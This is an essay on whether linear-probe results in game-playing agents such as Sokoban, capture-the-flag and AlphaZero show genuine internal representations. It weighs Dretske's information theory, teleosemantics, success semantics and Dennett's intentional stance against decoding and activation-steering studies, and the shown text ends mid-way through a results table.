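# When a probed state in a game-playing agent counts as a representation: information, teleosemantics, success semantics and the intentional stance

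## Game agents, probes and four accounts of what a state is about

A game-playing agent is a program that takes in what is currently visible of a game and returns a move. Many such agents are neural networks, which compute the move from the observation through a long series of calculations whose constants are learned in training. In a box-pushing game, nobody programs the network to record where the boxes are or which one it will push next. Yet researchers find that a small classifier, called a probe, can often predict such facts from the network's internal numbers alone, and they usually say that the network "represents" them. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1920s about what makes one thing a representation of another, and several of their conflicting answers bear on these experiments.

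### From observation to move

An agent's policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability that it chooses move a after observations o. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. The agent receives the board as an 8-by-8 grid with seven numbers per square, which an encoder converts into another grid of numbers. Three recurrent layers then process this grid, each keeping a memory (its "cell state") from one step to the next, and they run through three rounds of computation before the agent moves.

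A network's weights are constants set by training, and they stay the same from board to board. Its activations are the values its internal units take while it processes one input, so they vary with the position. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw the same distinction for language models and look for representations of the world among the activations, because these are the temporary states that a particular input produces. By the same reasoning, if anything in the Sokoban network is about the current board, it must change when the board does.

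Training sets the weights by way of reward. The training reward is a number that the agent receives for what happens in the game, and the return is the total reward over one game, or episode. One common family of methods plays many episodes and after each move applies an update of this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid o)$$

Here θ is the weights, α is a small step size, G is the return credited to the move, and b is a baseline, usually the network's own estimate of the expected return. The last factor is the direction to change the weights to make move a more likely in that situation. The update makes a move more likely if its return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

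The reward can arrive long after the moves that earned it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin 2026), agents see a stream of symbols, some of which they pick and the rest of which are random. The reward comes only at the end, and in one version it is 1 if the count of 1s is even and 0 otherwise. The agent sees every symbol but never the running count, which it has to track itself. The training method therefore needs a rule for dividing credit among the steps. Allchin compares giving every step the full final return with discounting, which gives earlier steps somewhat less. At a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as about 0.82 for a move made twenty steps before.

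No term in the update refers to boxes, running counts, or what any particular unit is supposed to track. If a unit varies with some feature of the game, either that variation helped the network choose moves that earned reward, or it came along with something that did, or it was there before training started.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a feature of the game from the agent's activations alone. They freeze the agent's weights, let it play, and record its activations and the true value of the feature at each step. Then they fit the classifier to those pairs.

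In the Sokoban study one such feature is, for each square, the direction in which the next box to leave that square will go: up, down, left, right or never. The smallest probe reads the 32 activations at the matching position of one layer's cell state. Call that list of numbers v. For each of the five answers k the probe has its own list of 32 weights and computes one score,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot v$$

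and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. That makes 160 adjustable numbers in all, too few for the probe to memorise much.

A probe should be judged on games it was not fitted to. Bush and colleagues fitted their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels. Allchin splits the recordings 70 to 30 by whole episodes. This matters because neighbouring steps of one game look alike, so a probe could otherwise do well on a step just by having seen the one before. A feature is decodable when the probe predicts it better than a stated baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer or reading the raw observation. The Sokoban probes beat probes on the raw board by a wide margin, which suggests that the agent, not the probe, had worked out where the boxes would go.

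Probes sometimes fail, which is part of what makes their successes informative. In 2022 *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* fed Go positions to frozen networks and trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations to predict Go terms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes reached 0.91 for "pincer", an attack on a corner approach, but only 0.58 for "force", a move that needs an immediate answer. The scores for those two words were the same whether the network had learned by imitation or by reinforcement. Three years later the Sokoban work decoded what the agent would go on to do, which is not shown on the board.

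In an earlier attempt, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) tried linear probes on agents trained on 50 million frames of Atari play. The probes did worse than the baselines, a result the paper calls preliminary. Allchin's experiments have since shown how much such outcomes can depend on the training algorithm, training budget and task structure, even where the same kind of network can hold the hidden state when trained to do so.

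### Going together and getting it wrong

So a good score shows that a pattern of activations in the network goes with a feature of the game. Many philosophers hold that a state must also be capable of being false to count as a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. Something in that person's head has the content *cat*, but there is no cat. This is misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that is false of the situation it is in.

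Correlation alone has trouble accounting for such mistakes. If a state represented whatever causes it, the crumpled paper that caused the *cat* state would make its content *cat or crumpled paper*, and the person would have made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise it against claims that large models come to represent the structure of reality. In their example, a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off. They add that this state correlates with the light a dog reflects and the image it casts on the retina just as faithfully as with the dog.

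Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give a neater illustration that applies almost unchanged to probes. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup that stands on the right. Their visual system carries exactly as much information about the cup's location as before, because the flip loses nothing. A probe fitted afresh to the flipped states would score as well as the old one did on the unflipped ones, so a measure of information cannot detect what went wrong in the reach. The information-only notion is useful for much work in machine learning, where any function of the data counts as a representation of it, and Baker and colleagues do not call it a mistake. But on that notion a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and anyone who wants representation to explain behaviour will need a stricter notion.

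A probe's errors are also hard to interpret. Suppose a probe gets 95% of held-out positions right. The other 5% might be positions where the probe fits the activations badly, or positions where the agent itself was wrong about the game and the probe read its state correctly. The score counts both as errors, so telling them apart requires a view about what the state is supposed to be about.

Decodability also does not settle whether the agent uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein warn that a probe may find something in a model's activations that the model itself never uses. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls is easy to decode from the rat's brain but does not help it find the way. To test whether an agent uses the information, researchers have to intervene by editing the activations directly and checking whether behaviour changes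 as the probe's reading predicts.

### Four accounts of content

A theory of content explains what makes a state about one thing and not another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) frames the issue for neural networks as whether the content of an activation vector depends on environmental inputs, behavioural outputs, training examples or the vector's relations to other representations. The four accounts below differ largely over which of these they use to determine content.

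On Fred Dretske's 1981 account, a state carries information about whatever its occurrence makes certain, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that it make something more probable. If the doorbell in some neighbourhood rings only when a person is at the door, the ringing indicates a visitor. If squirrels start pressing the buttons, it no longer does. For a probed state, the question is what it indicates. Of the four accounts, this is the closest to what a probe measures, but it leaves no room for error, because if a ring guarantees a visitor, no ring can be false. Dretske came to accept this, and later held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

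Teleosemantics is the family of views on which a state's content depends on what the state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, is supposed to do. On the historical reading most of these philosophers favour, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured or kept it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, and this is how the view allows for error. Ruth Millikan separates the producer of a sign, the mechanism that brings it about, from its consumer, the mechanism that acts on it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies this to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. What each call means depends on the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive. For a probed state, then, the question is which effect selection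 kept it for. Landau and Keren point to Nicholas Shea's version, on which learning from feedback, as well as evolution, can give internal states their functions, so the account could apply to agents that learn from reward.

Success semantics defines what a belief is about by the conditions under which the actions it causes succeed. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, traces the idea to a 1927 remark by Frank Ramsey about a chicken and some caterpillars. The chicken's behaviour towards the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that the chicken may be said to believe that they are. J. T. Whyte generalised this in 1990, holding that a belief is true under exactly the condition that guarantees that the actions it causes, together with a desire, will fulfil that desire. Applying this to a probed state means asking under what condition acting on it succeeds,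 which requires something to play the role of the desire. Reward is the obvious candidate in a game agent, but it is far from clear that an agent wants the reward it was trained on.

Daniel Dennett's approach starts from the observer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the example of a chess computer too complicated for anyone to predict from its program or wiring. An opponent can still predict it by working out the best move for a player with the computer's goals and information. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that it makes no difference to the calculation whether one speaks of the machine's beliefs or of its "information-store". On this view, the test of a belief ascription is whether it predicts the agent. Dennett later added that a good ascription picks out a "real pattern", a regularity that allows a description shorter than a list of the data. This predictive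 test applies to the agent as a whole, and an observer could carry it out without looking inside the network, so it is unclear what a probe would add.

These accounts differ on two issues when applied to a trained network. The first is whether they can distinguish a state that represents a feature from one that only correlates with it. The second is what role they give to training history. Reward is the closest thing to a purpose in how a game agent is made, and teleosemantics can readily use it to determine what a state is *for*. Dretske's 1981 notion of information has no use for reward, because on that notion what a state indicates depends on present regularities, regardless of how the state came about.

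### The two-door agent

Real networks spread their features over many units, and their training history is hard to trace through millions of small updates, so it helps to have an example in which everything is known. The two-door agent is invented and has never been trained, and its numbers are stipulated.

In each episode, an apple is behind either the left door or the right door with equal probability. The agent starts in a room where it sees a lamp lit over one of the doors and a wall in one of two colours, one for each door. The lamp is over the apple's door in 95% of episodes, and the wall colour matches the apple's door in 80%. Their errors are independent. The agent then walks down a corridor from which it can see neither the lamp nor the wall, picks a door, and gets a training reward of 1 if the apple is there and 0 if not.

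To do well, the agent must carry information down the corridor. Unit *h* stores the side of the lamp and unit *g* stores the colour of the wall. The trained policy goes through the door that *h* indicates and ignores *g*, so its average return is 0.95.

Ignoring the wall may look like a waste of evidence, but it costs nothing. Take an episode where the lamp is on the left and the wall has the colour for the right. The chances of arriving at that combination are

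$$\text{apple left: } 0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.095$$
$$\text{apple right: } 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.020$$

and so the apple is behind the lamp's door in 0.095 out of 0.115 such cases, or about 83%. When lamp and wall agree, the figure is about 99%. The wall colour therefore changes how confident one should be and never which door is best, and no policy can average more than 0.95. In this it differs a little from the wall texture in the maze of Baker and colleagues, which tells the rat nothing about where the food is. The colour is perfectly good evidence about the apple. The agent just has no occasion to act on it.

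A probe run on the activations in the corridor would recover both the lamp's side from *h* and the wall's colour from *g* without error, but its scores would not show that only one of the two units affects the choice of door. It would also recover the apple's side from *h* on 95% of held-out episodes.

The accounts can disagree about the remaining 5%. In Allchin's tasks the hidden state follows with certainty from what the agent has seen, so an agent that loses track of it has made an avoidable mistake. The two-door agent can do everything right and still lose. Suppose the lamp lights over the left door, *h* stores "left" and the agent goes left, but the apple is on the right. If *h* is about the lamp, it was accurate and the agent was unlucky, but if it is about the apple, it was false.

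## Decoding studies and informational content

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), an agent has knowledge of a feature of the game, such as where a flag is, if a logistic regression (a linear probe for yes/no answers) accurately predicts that feature from the agent's internal state. This definition comes close to a pure information account of content, because it uses decodability as a proxy for information and doesn't depend on what the agent does with that information.

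### The capture-the-flag agent

The game is a version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Each agent sees an 84-by-84-pixel view of a map that changes from game to game, and has to remember anything that leaves the view. Its network is recurrent, with one part that updates at every step and another that updates more slowly. The researchers trained thirty agents together for about 450,000 games. Reward came from thirteen kinds of event, such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent, and a slower selection process adjusted how much each event counted according to which agents won.

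They took the true state of the game from the game engine and wrote 40 yes/no questions about it, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 features. They fitted a probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on held-out episodes. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher reading to a random "yes" situation than to a random "no" situation. Guessing gives 50%.

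The probe scored 91% on whether both flags were stray, meaning dropped away from their bases. The same probe scored 70% on an agent trained only against copies of itself. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Tagging and the teammate's situation became decodable later.

Some features ended up in a single unit. Jaderberg and colleagues report that one unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. They counted a unit as selective for a feature if one threshold on the unit's value correctly classified whether the feature was present on more than 97% of the steps in 100 recorded games. This standard is easier to meet for a rare feature, since always answering "no" scores 97% on something that is true 3% of the time. After 45,000 training games this kind of information was spread over many units,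 and by about 200,000 games one unit carried it.

The 70% is a score for another trained agent, so the gap between 91% and 70% shows that one training method produced a state more closely tied to the flags than another did. To measure how much training added, the researchers also probed an untrained copy of the agent with random weights. They did not probe the pixels, though. Players can see the status of the flags on the screen, so a probe might get some of the answers from a single frame.

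They describe the knowledge as emerging purely through reinforcement learning. However, the agents were also trained on two auxiliary tasks, predicting reward and learning to control the pixels on the screen. Both tasks adjust the same recurrent state that the probes read, so the 91% cannot be attributed to game points alone.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Three years later, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed for a much richer set of concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without seeing human games. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, which a search procedure uses to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the result of the game. Winning and losing therefore shape the weights as outcomes to predict,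 which is less direct than the reward update in the previous section. The probes used the network alone, without the search.

The network has 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations after each. The researchers saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during a million training steps. At many checkpoints, they fitted a separate probe for each concept at each block. A "concept" was any function that takes a position and returns a number. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written evaluation separately scores features such as material, king safety, mobility and threats. The researchers wrote another 116, including whether a position contains a fork or a pin.

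Each probe was a weighted sum of the activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score on held-out positions was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

where c is the true value of the concept in position m, ĉ is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The probes fitted 100,000 positions from human games and faced 30,000 new ones.

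Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score, a single number for which side stands better. Their accuracy started to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on, r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks of the network. Accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave much the same results. The probes could read piece counts straight off the input, however, and some concepts, many of them to do with pawns, stayed hard to predict throughout training.

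McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In twelve of these the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Their explanation is that Stockfish can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens in its evaluation because it searches deeper in such positions, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. So in some of these "errors" the probe probably read the network correctly, and Stockfish's score was the wrong thing to compare it with. McGrath and colleagues warn that this is likely to be an exceptional case, and that many errors will just be failures of the probe.

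They also write that the method measures "only a proximate correlation" between human concepts and activations, not causation in any form. A network might contain something that correlates with a concept without containing the concept itself, and a probe cannot distinguish the two cases. Testing on held-out positions shows only that the correlation carries over to new positions of the same kind. The positions came from human games, chosen so that every checkpoint faced the same test, while AlphaZero learned from its own games. The probes therefore measured a relation between activations and concepts in the sort of positions that people reach.

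The 2025 Sokoban study avoided relying on human concepts by probing for the agent's own future behavior. But a probe's score still has to be judged against a baseline, as it did in 2018.

### What a score has to beat

A decoder can score well just by learning which answers are common. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents to explore a three-dimensional room. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an object for the first time, and the rewards were renewed once it had visited them all. The researchers then trained a separate network, larger than a linear probe, to answer questions such as "What shape is the green object?" from the agent's final internal state. When asked whether the room held equal numbers of two kinds of object, the decoder for an agent trained on reward alone scored 70%. A decoder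 whose agent had received blank images also scored 70% in this way, so the first score is no evidence that the agent's state carried information about the numbers of objects.

On the shape question, the blank-image baseline and the reward-trained agent both fell to 4%. The agent had explored well and visited every object more than once, and deeper decoders did not help. Reaching a chair earned the same reward as reaching a teddy bear, so the reward did not favour weights that kept shape in memory. Another agent, trained with the same reward and an added loss for predicting future images, reached 72%. Das and colleagues also tried a second predictive loss, which led to good exploration but left shape accuracy at about chance. Results on Allchin's 2026 memory tasks are similarly sensitive to the training method.

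A feature can be decodable even if it was not needed in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this for language models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one encoder the accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

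Much of this came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. With random initial vectors, the same type of encoder's accuracy on the full data fell from about 82% to 61%, which is still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also found that models encode a feature well above chance even when it is spread through the training data as random noise. Game agents usually start from random weights, so the word-vector explanation does not carry over to them, but they could still encode features incidentally.

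An untrained network is the natural control for a probe's score, and it can be surprisingly hard to beat. A random network already mixes its inputs into thousands of new combinations, and a linear probe can sometimes find a feature in these that it could not find in the raw input. McGrath and colleagues urge caution for this reason, since even their untrained network gives a probe many more numbers than the board does. Their plots run from the start of training, so they show how well a probe scored before AlphaZero had learned anything.

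Another worry is that the probe learns the task itself rather than reading the answer from the network. To test for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which fit the same probe again to randomised labels. The difference between the real score and the control score is the probe's "selectivity". A probe that scores almost as well on random labels has enough capacity to memorise them. McGrath and colleagues used a similar control, a "concept" whose values were random numbers. This can detect a fitting procedure that finds patterns in noise, but not a confounder, because random numbers have none.

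To rule out confounders, a decoding study needs a control that shares the data's accidental regularities. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) illustrates the problem, though it is a single-author preprint and concerns language models. Several groups had measured how well a model recognises that it is under evaluation by using the difference between its average activations on prompts that announce a test and on ordinary prompts. Noël built a direction that carried no information about evaluation, and it still reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score, because the two sets of test prompts differed so much on the surface that many directions would separate them. Changing only the wording of the contrasting prompts also moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

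The equivalent in a game would be a feature that mostly appears late in an episode, or on one kind of map. Any unit that correlates with elapsed time would then predict the late feature, and an untrained recurrent network might well predict it too. Random labels would not reveal the problem, so the most useful comparison is a probe on the confounder itself, here elapsed time or map type.

### Why a deeper layer can decode better

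In AlphaZero, probes often did better on deeper layers than on the input, even though the deeper layers cannot contain more information about the game than the input does.

Mutual information makes this exact. The uncertainty in a feature C, measured in bits, is its entropy H(C), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something already certain. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty:

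$$I(C;Z) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z)$$

Let X be everything the network has received and Z any set of activations computed from it. The data processing inequality then states that

$$I(C;Z) \le I(C;X)$$

because whatever Z shows about C, someone holding X could work out by running the network. In chess the bound is as tight as it could be, since each concept is a function of the position and the input fixes its value completely. For a recurrent agent, X must be the full history of what it has seen and done. Its state can easily carry more about the game than the *current* frame does, and this is what memory is for. So a probe on the current frame is a test of memory and format together, while a probe on the whole history is a test of format alone.

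I use "format" to mean how much computation it takes to extract the answer. Suppose two units, a and b, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and we want to know whether they are equal. Their values determine the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. If the next layer computes a third unit, the product ab, a linear probe on all three units is perfect, because 1 − a − b + 2ab is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are not. The product adds no information, since it is computed from a and b, but it allows a weighted sum to give the answer.

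Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use an encrypted document to bring out the same point. The encrypted and the plain version carry equal information about the document's topic, but only one is any use without the key. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from the data processing inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information was never the right target, and they measure *usable* information relative to a chosen family V of probes:

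$$I_V(Z \to C) = H_V(C) - H_V(C \mid Z)$$

The last term is the smallest average error, in bits, that any probe in V achieves when predicting C from Z, and the first term is the smallest average error without Z. If V contains every possible function, the quantity equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, computation can increase it, as the product unit did.

They use this measure to fix a problem with baselines. The usual practice is to score a probe on a layer, score another on a baseline B such as the input, and subtract. But suppose the layer has dropped what was easy to read off the input and kept only what was hard. Subtraction would then make the layer look worse than the baseline, although it holds something the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

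$$\text{Perf}([B; Z]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Conditional probing compares a probe that receives both the baseline and the layer with one that receives the baseline and zeros in place of the layer. In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's probing score from the layer's had suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. With conditional probing, only the information already available in the input layer decayed, while the information that depended on context lasted much deeper into the network.

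In the well-trained AlphaZero network, probe accuracy for threats and piece-count difference similarly peaked at an early block and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in further calculation and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Conditioning on the input would show whether the late layers still hold information about threats that is not easily read from the board, but not whether the network uses it.

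Usable information is an awkward basis for a theory of content because what counts as usable depends on V, the family of probes the experimenter picks. Linear probes can be defended because each layer of the network starts by taking weighted sums of the one before, so the probe stands in for the next layer. This defense is sensible, but it brings in the part of the system that acts on the state, which an information account was meant to do without. Baker and colleagues allow for this in a three-level scheme of representation.

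### Certainty, probability and the learning period

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) has an exact definition to compare with these measurements. A signal r carries the information that p when

$$P(p \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(p \mid k) < 1$$

where k is what the receiver already knows. The probabilities also take for granted stable background conditions, such as the wiring of a doorbell. So the signal has to make p certain, and p must not have been certain anyway.

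Dretske insisted on certainty because he thought that information should survive being passed along, and only a probability of 1 guarantees this. Suppose 95% were enough, and a message passes down a chain in which each link agrees with the one before it 95% of the time. Every link would carry the information about its predecessor. But agreement between the ends would fall to about 90% after two links and about 67% after ten, so the last link would not carry information about the first.

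Applying the definition to a network requires deciding what the signal is. If it is the complete list of activations, the condition is much too easy to meet in chess. Each position determines the value of every concept, so if no two positions produce the same activations, the activations determine those values too. This probably holds for many layers of an untrained network, which would then carry the information that Black's king is unsafe, along with every other fact about the board, including those the probes failed to recover.

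A more natural choice is to treat all the activations on one side of a probe's decision boundary as one signal. For the features in these studies, the feature is rarely present every time the activations fall on the "yes" side. An area under the curve of 91% does not give the probability that it is present, because that measure does not depend on how common the feature is. Suppose a feature is present 2% of the time, and a probe detects 90% of those cases with a 10% false alarm rate. The probe reads "yes" in 11.6% of all cases, but the feature is present in only 1.8% of all cases where it does so, or about 16% of the "yes" readings. On Dretske's definition, this signal carries no information that the feature is present, though the feature is about eight times as likely when the probe reads "yes" as it is overall.

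Weaker accounts count a change in probability as information. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms defines a signal's content as the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. This suits probe results much better than stricter accounts do, and it lets content come in degrees. But a state then carries information about nearly everything. A unit that tracks the number of pieces on the board, for example, also carries some information about how long the game has lasted, how safe both kings are, and whether the players have castled.

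On the strict version, a state carries the information that p only if p is true, so, as with the doorbell, its content can't be false. The weaker version doesn't allow for error either, because a signal that raises the probability of p to 16% still raises it when p is false.

Dretske saw that his own version had this problem, and in the same book he tried to solve it by appealing to learning. While a child is learning to recognise robins, a teacher makes sure that the examples are clear, so the child forms an inner state that carries the information that a robin is present. This fixes the state's content. A poor view or a different bird can later trigger the state, which then keeps its content and is false.

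Jerry Fodor objected in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that nothing marks the end of the learning period. People keep adjusting how they use a concept, so there is no moment when mistakes stop being part of learning and become real errors. Trained networks seem at first to escape this objection, because their training ends at a definite point, after which their weights stay fixed.

I don't think they escape it, because a sharp line can still be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues call their training length of a million steps arbitrary. The probes' accuracy for Stockfish's score had levelled off by 128,000 steps, and nothing about the network's relation to the board obviously changed at the millionth. In the capture-the-flag agent, the information about a teammate holding the flag was spread over many units at one stage and concentrated in one unit at another. If training had stopped at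 45,000 games, a different state would have had the fixed content.

Dretske's learning period is also harder to apply to networks because it relies on a teacher who guarantees that the state carries the information during learning. A game agent has no such teacher and learns from whatever situations turn up, including misleading ones. Even if training ends sharply, the disjunction problem remains. By his 1988 book, Dretske had replaced the learning period with his account of functions.

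### Counting bits in the two-door agent

In the two-door agent, *h* stores the lamp's side, which matches the apple's door in 95% of episodes, and *g* stores the wall's colour, which matches it in 80%. Each of the three features is a fair coin by itself, so each has an entropy of 1 bit, and the agent stores the lamp and the wall without error. The information that a unit carries about the apple is therefore 1 bit minus the uncertainty that remains:

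$$I(h;\text{apple}) = 1 - H(0.05) = 1 - 0.29 = 0.71$$
$$I(g;\text{apple}) = 1 - H(0.20) = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28$$

with H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Lamp and wall agree in 77% of episodes, because both tend to match the apple, and this gives the remaining figures.

| Unit | About the lamp | About the wall | About the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1 bit | 0.22 bits | 0.71 bits |
| *g* | 0.22 bits | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |

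On Dretske's strict definition, *h* carries information about which side the lamp is on but none about the apple, unless one adds "the lamp is right today" to the background conditions. In that case, *h* carries information about the apple only because of how the background conditions were chosen. Appealing to a learning period would not help, since the lamp was also wrong in 5% of training episodes. On the weaker accounts, *h* is informative about all three features, including the wall, which has no effect on *h*. A probe for the wall's colour that reads only *h* would be right 77% of the time. This is the simplest form of the confounder that McGrath and colleagues describe.

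The unit *g* carries 0.43 bits less information about the apple than *h*, so subtracting *h* as the baseline would give *g* a negative score. With conditional probing, *g* adds 0.06 bits to what *h* carries, for a total of 0.77. If the probes were scored by accuracy instead of bits, the gain would be zero, because the wall never changes which door is the better guess.

The rule that a state is about whatever it carries *most* information about would assign a single content to each state in the table, the lamp for *h* and the wall for *g*. It also allows for error, since a noisy unit could carry more information about the lamp than about anything else and still sometimes be wrong. But the rule tends to make every state about the agent's own input. The apple influences *h* only through the lamp, and the lamp influences *h* only through the pixels the agent receives. By the data processing inequality,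 information cannot increase along such a chain, so *h* carries at least as much information about the pixels as about the lamp or the apple.

A state that combines several cues can match the apple more often than it matches any one of them. For example, a unit that took a majority vote of three independent cues, each right 80% of the time, would match the apple in about 90% of episodes and any one cue in only 84%. Jaderberg and colleagues may have found something similar in their capture-the-flag agent. In one situation they analysed, a unit for whether an opponent holds the flag was sensitive first to the opponent carrying it and later to the status display on the screen. It seems more natural to say that such a unit is about the flag than about either kind of evidence. But the unit must carry at least as much information about the complete pattern of evidence as about the flag, so the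 amount of information cannot justify preferring the flag.

Information measures distinguish *h* from a unit unrelated to the room, and good controls distinguish what a network has learned from what any network or any probe would show. Of the things *h* correlates with, it carries more information about the lamp than about the apple, even though the reward depends on the apple. These measures also don't capture the biggest difference between *h* and *g*, which is that the agent picks its door by *h* and ignores *g*. If the agent did the reverse, every number in the table would be the same.

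## Intervention studies: whether the agent uses what the probe reads

If a researcher flips unit *h* while the two-door agent is in the corridor, a stored "left" becomes "right" and vice versa, and the agent walks to the door opposite the lamp. The apple is there in only 5% of episodes, so the average return drops from 0.95 to 0.05. Flipping unit *g* in the corridor leaves the return at 0.95, because the choice of door doesn't depend on *g*.

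In a real network, nobody knows beforehand what to flip, since the network may spread a feature over many units and use each unit for several features. A probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can push the activations along that direction and watch what the agent does. The AlphaZero researchers only decoded the network's states, but others have intervened in this way on agents that play Sokoban and on a network trained on Othello games.

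### Turning a probe into an edit

A linear probe's score for answer k is w_k · v, the weights for that answer applied to the activations v. The simplest edit adds the weights to the activations, which changes the score like this:

$$l_k' = w_k \cdot (v + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The added term, ‖w_k‖², is a sum of squares, so the score for k always goes up. The score of any other answer j changes by w_j · w_k, so k gains on j as long as w_j · w_k is less than ‖w_k‖². Bush and colleagues used this edit on their Sokoban agent.

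Its size is the same whatever the activations were, so it may be too weak in one position and needlessly strong in another. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked instead for the smallest change that would bring the score up to a chosen level α. Any change to v has a part along the probe's weights and a part at right angles to them. The part at right angles has no effect on the score, so the smallest sufficient change lies entirely along the weights:

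$$v' = v + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - w_k \cdot v)}{\lVert w_k \rVert^2}\, w_k$$

For example, if w_k = (3, 4), then ‖w_k‖² = 25. With a current score of 5 and a target of 30, the fraction is 1 and the edit adds (3, 4) to the activations. If the score is already 30 or more, the edit adds nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing answers to zero.

Researchers build both edits from the probe, so the edits are bound to change its reading, and the only evidence is what the agent does afterwards. A lower return is weak evidence, since most large disturbances make a network play worse. The agent has to do the particular thing that the new reading predicts, and do it more often than it would without the edit or after an equally large edit in an arbitrary direction. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar point. If a model uses certain activations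 to track parts of speech, removing them should make it worse at handling parts of speech. If it only gets worse at telling dogs from horses, those activations don't have that role.

### Steering the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which a box will next leave each square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. In both cases, the possible answers are the four directions and "never".

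A probe that always answered "never" would often be right, because that is the correct answer for many squares. The researchers therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which weights the five answers equally, however rare each one is. A probe given a 3-by-3 patch of the agent's activations did hardly any better than one given the activations for a single square. The network evidently keeps the information about a square at the matching position in its own grid, so researchers know where to make the edit.

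Bush and colleagues tested the edits on two types of level. They designed 25 levels of each type, then reflected and rotated them to get 200 of each. In one type, all the boxes and targets are in one region, which the agent can reach by a short path or a long one. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit adds the "never" weights along the short route at every step. It also adds the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent has made that first move or push. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This is a good test because an agent that the edit had merely confused would probably not solve the level at all.

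The control used the same edits, but with random probe weights scaled to about the same length as the trained ones. The success rates are averages over five probes of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
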